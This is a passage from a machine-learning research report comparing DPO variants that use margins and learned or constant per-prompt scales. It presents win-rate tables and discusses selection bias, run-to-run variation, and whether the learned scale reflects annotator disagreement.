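| Margins, constant scale | 58.1 | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| Margins, learned scale, score 1 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 15.8 |
| Margins, learned scale, score 2 | 59.4 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
| Margins, length-normalised, constant scale | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| Margins, length-normalised, learned scale | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |

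The last method did best on all three tests. The researchers selected it using the 400 prompts, so 65.3 per cent is a fairer estimate of its advantage over DPO than 68.0. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, it beat the version with a constant scale 57.7 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 54.3 to 61.0). The learned scale therefore seems to help, but it helped much less without length normalisation. It added only one point with the second formula, although that policy used a scale from a smaller model.

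Smaller differences are less reliable. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the second formula beat the first on one set of prompts and lost to it on the other. Loosening the constraints on the scale raised that model's win rate from 62.6 to 68.8 per cent on the 400 prompts, but lowered it from 61.5 to 61.0 per cent on the 800. The main comparisons also used one training run per method, so their intervals don't include the variation between runs.

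The researchers warn that the learned scale may not measure the annotators' noise. Training raises the scale when an auxiliary policy's gap is smaller than the margin and lowers it when the gap is larger. A prompt can therefore get a large scale because annotators disagree about it, the task is hard for the auxiliary policy, or the margin is too large. The experiment also discarded ties, which could have provided more direct evidence about noise. Ties made up 22 per cent of the comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 6 per cent in HelpSteer3.

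Learning the scale together with the policy worked poorly. In an early experiment, nearly every prompt's scale rose to the upper limit of 2, because most gaps were smaller than their margins and a larger scale reduced the loss from falling short. The resulting policy won 52.6 per cent of contests against one trained with a constant scale, which was not distinguishable from chance.

Another experiment trained the scale directly on how much annotators disagreed about each pair. On unseen prompts, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual disagreement. Giving the network the responses as well raised this to 0.027. The 1-billion-parameter policies trained with the prompt-based scale won 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons against DPO, while policies trained with margins and a constant scale won just over half. A scale may therefore improve a policy even if it contains almost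 no information about which prompts annotators disagree on.
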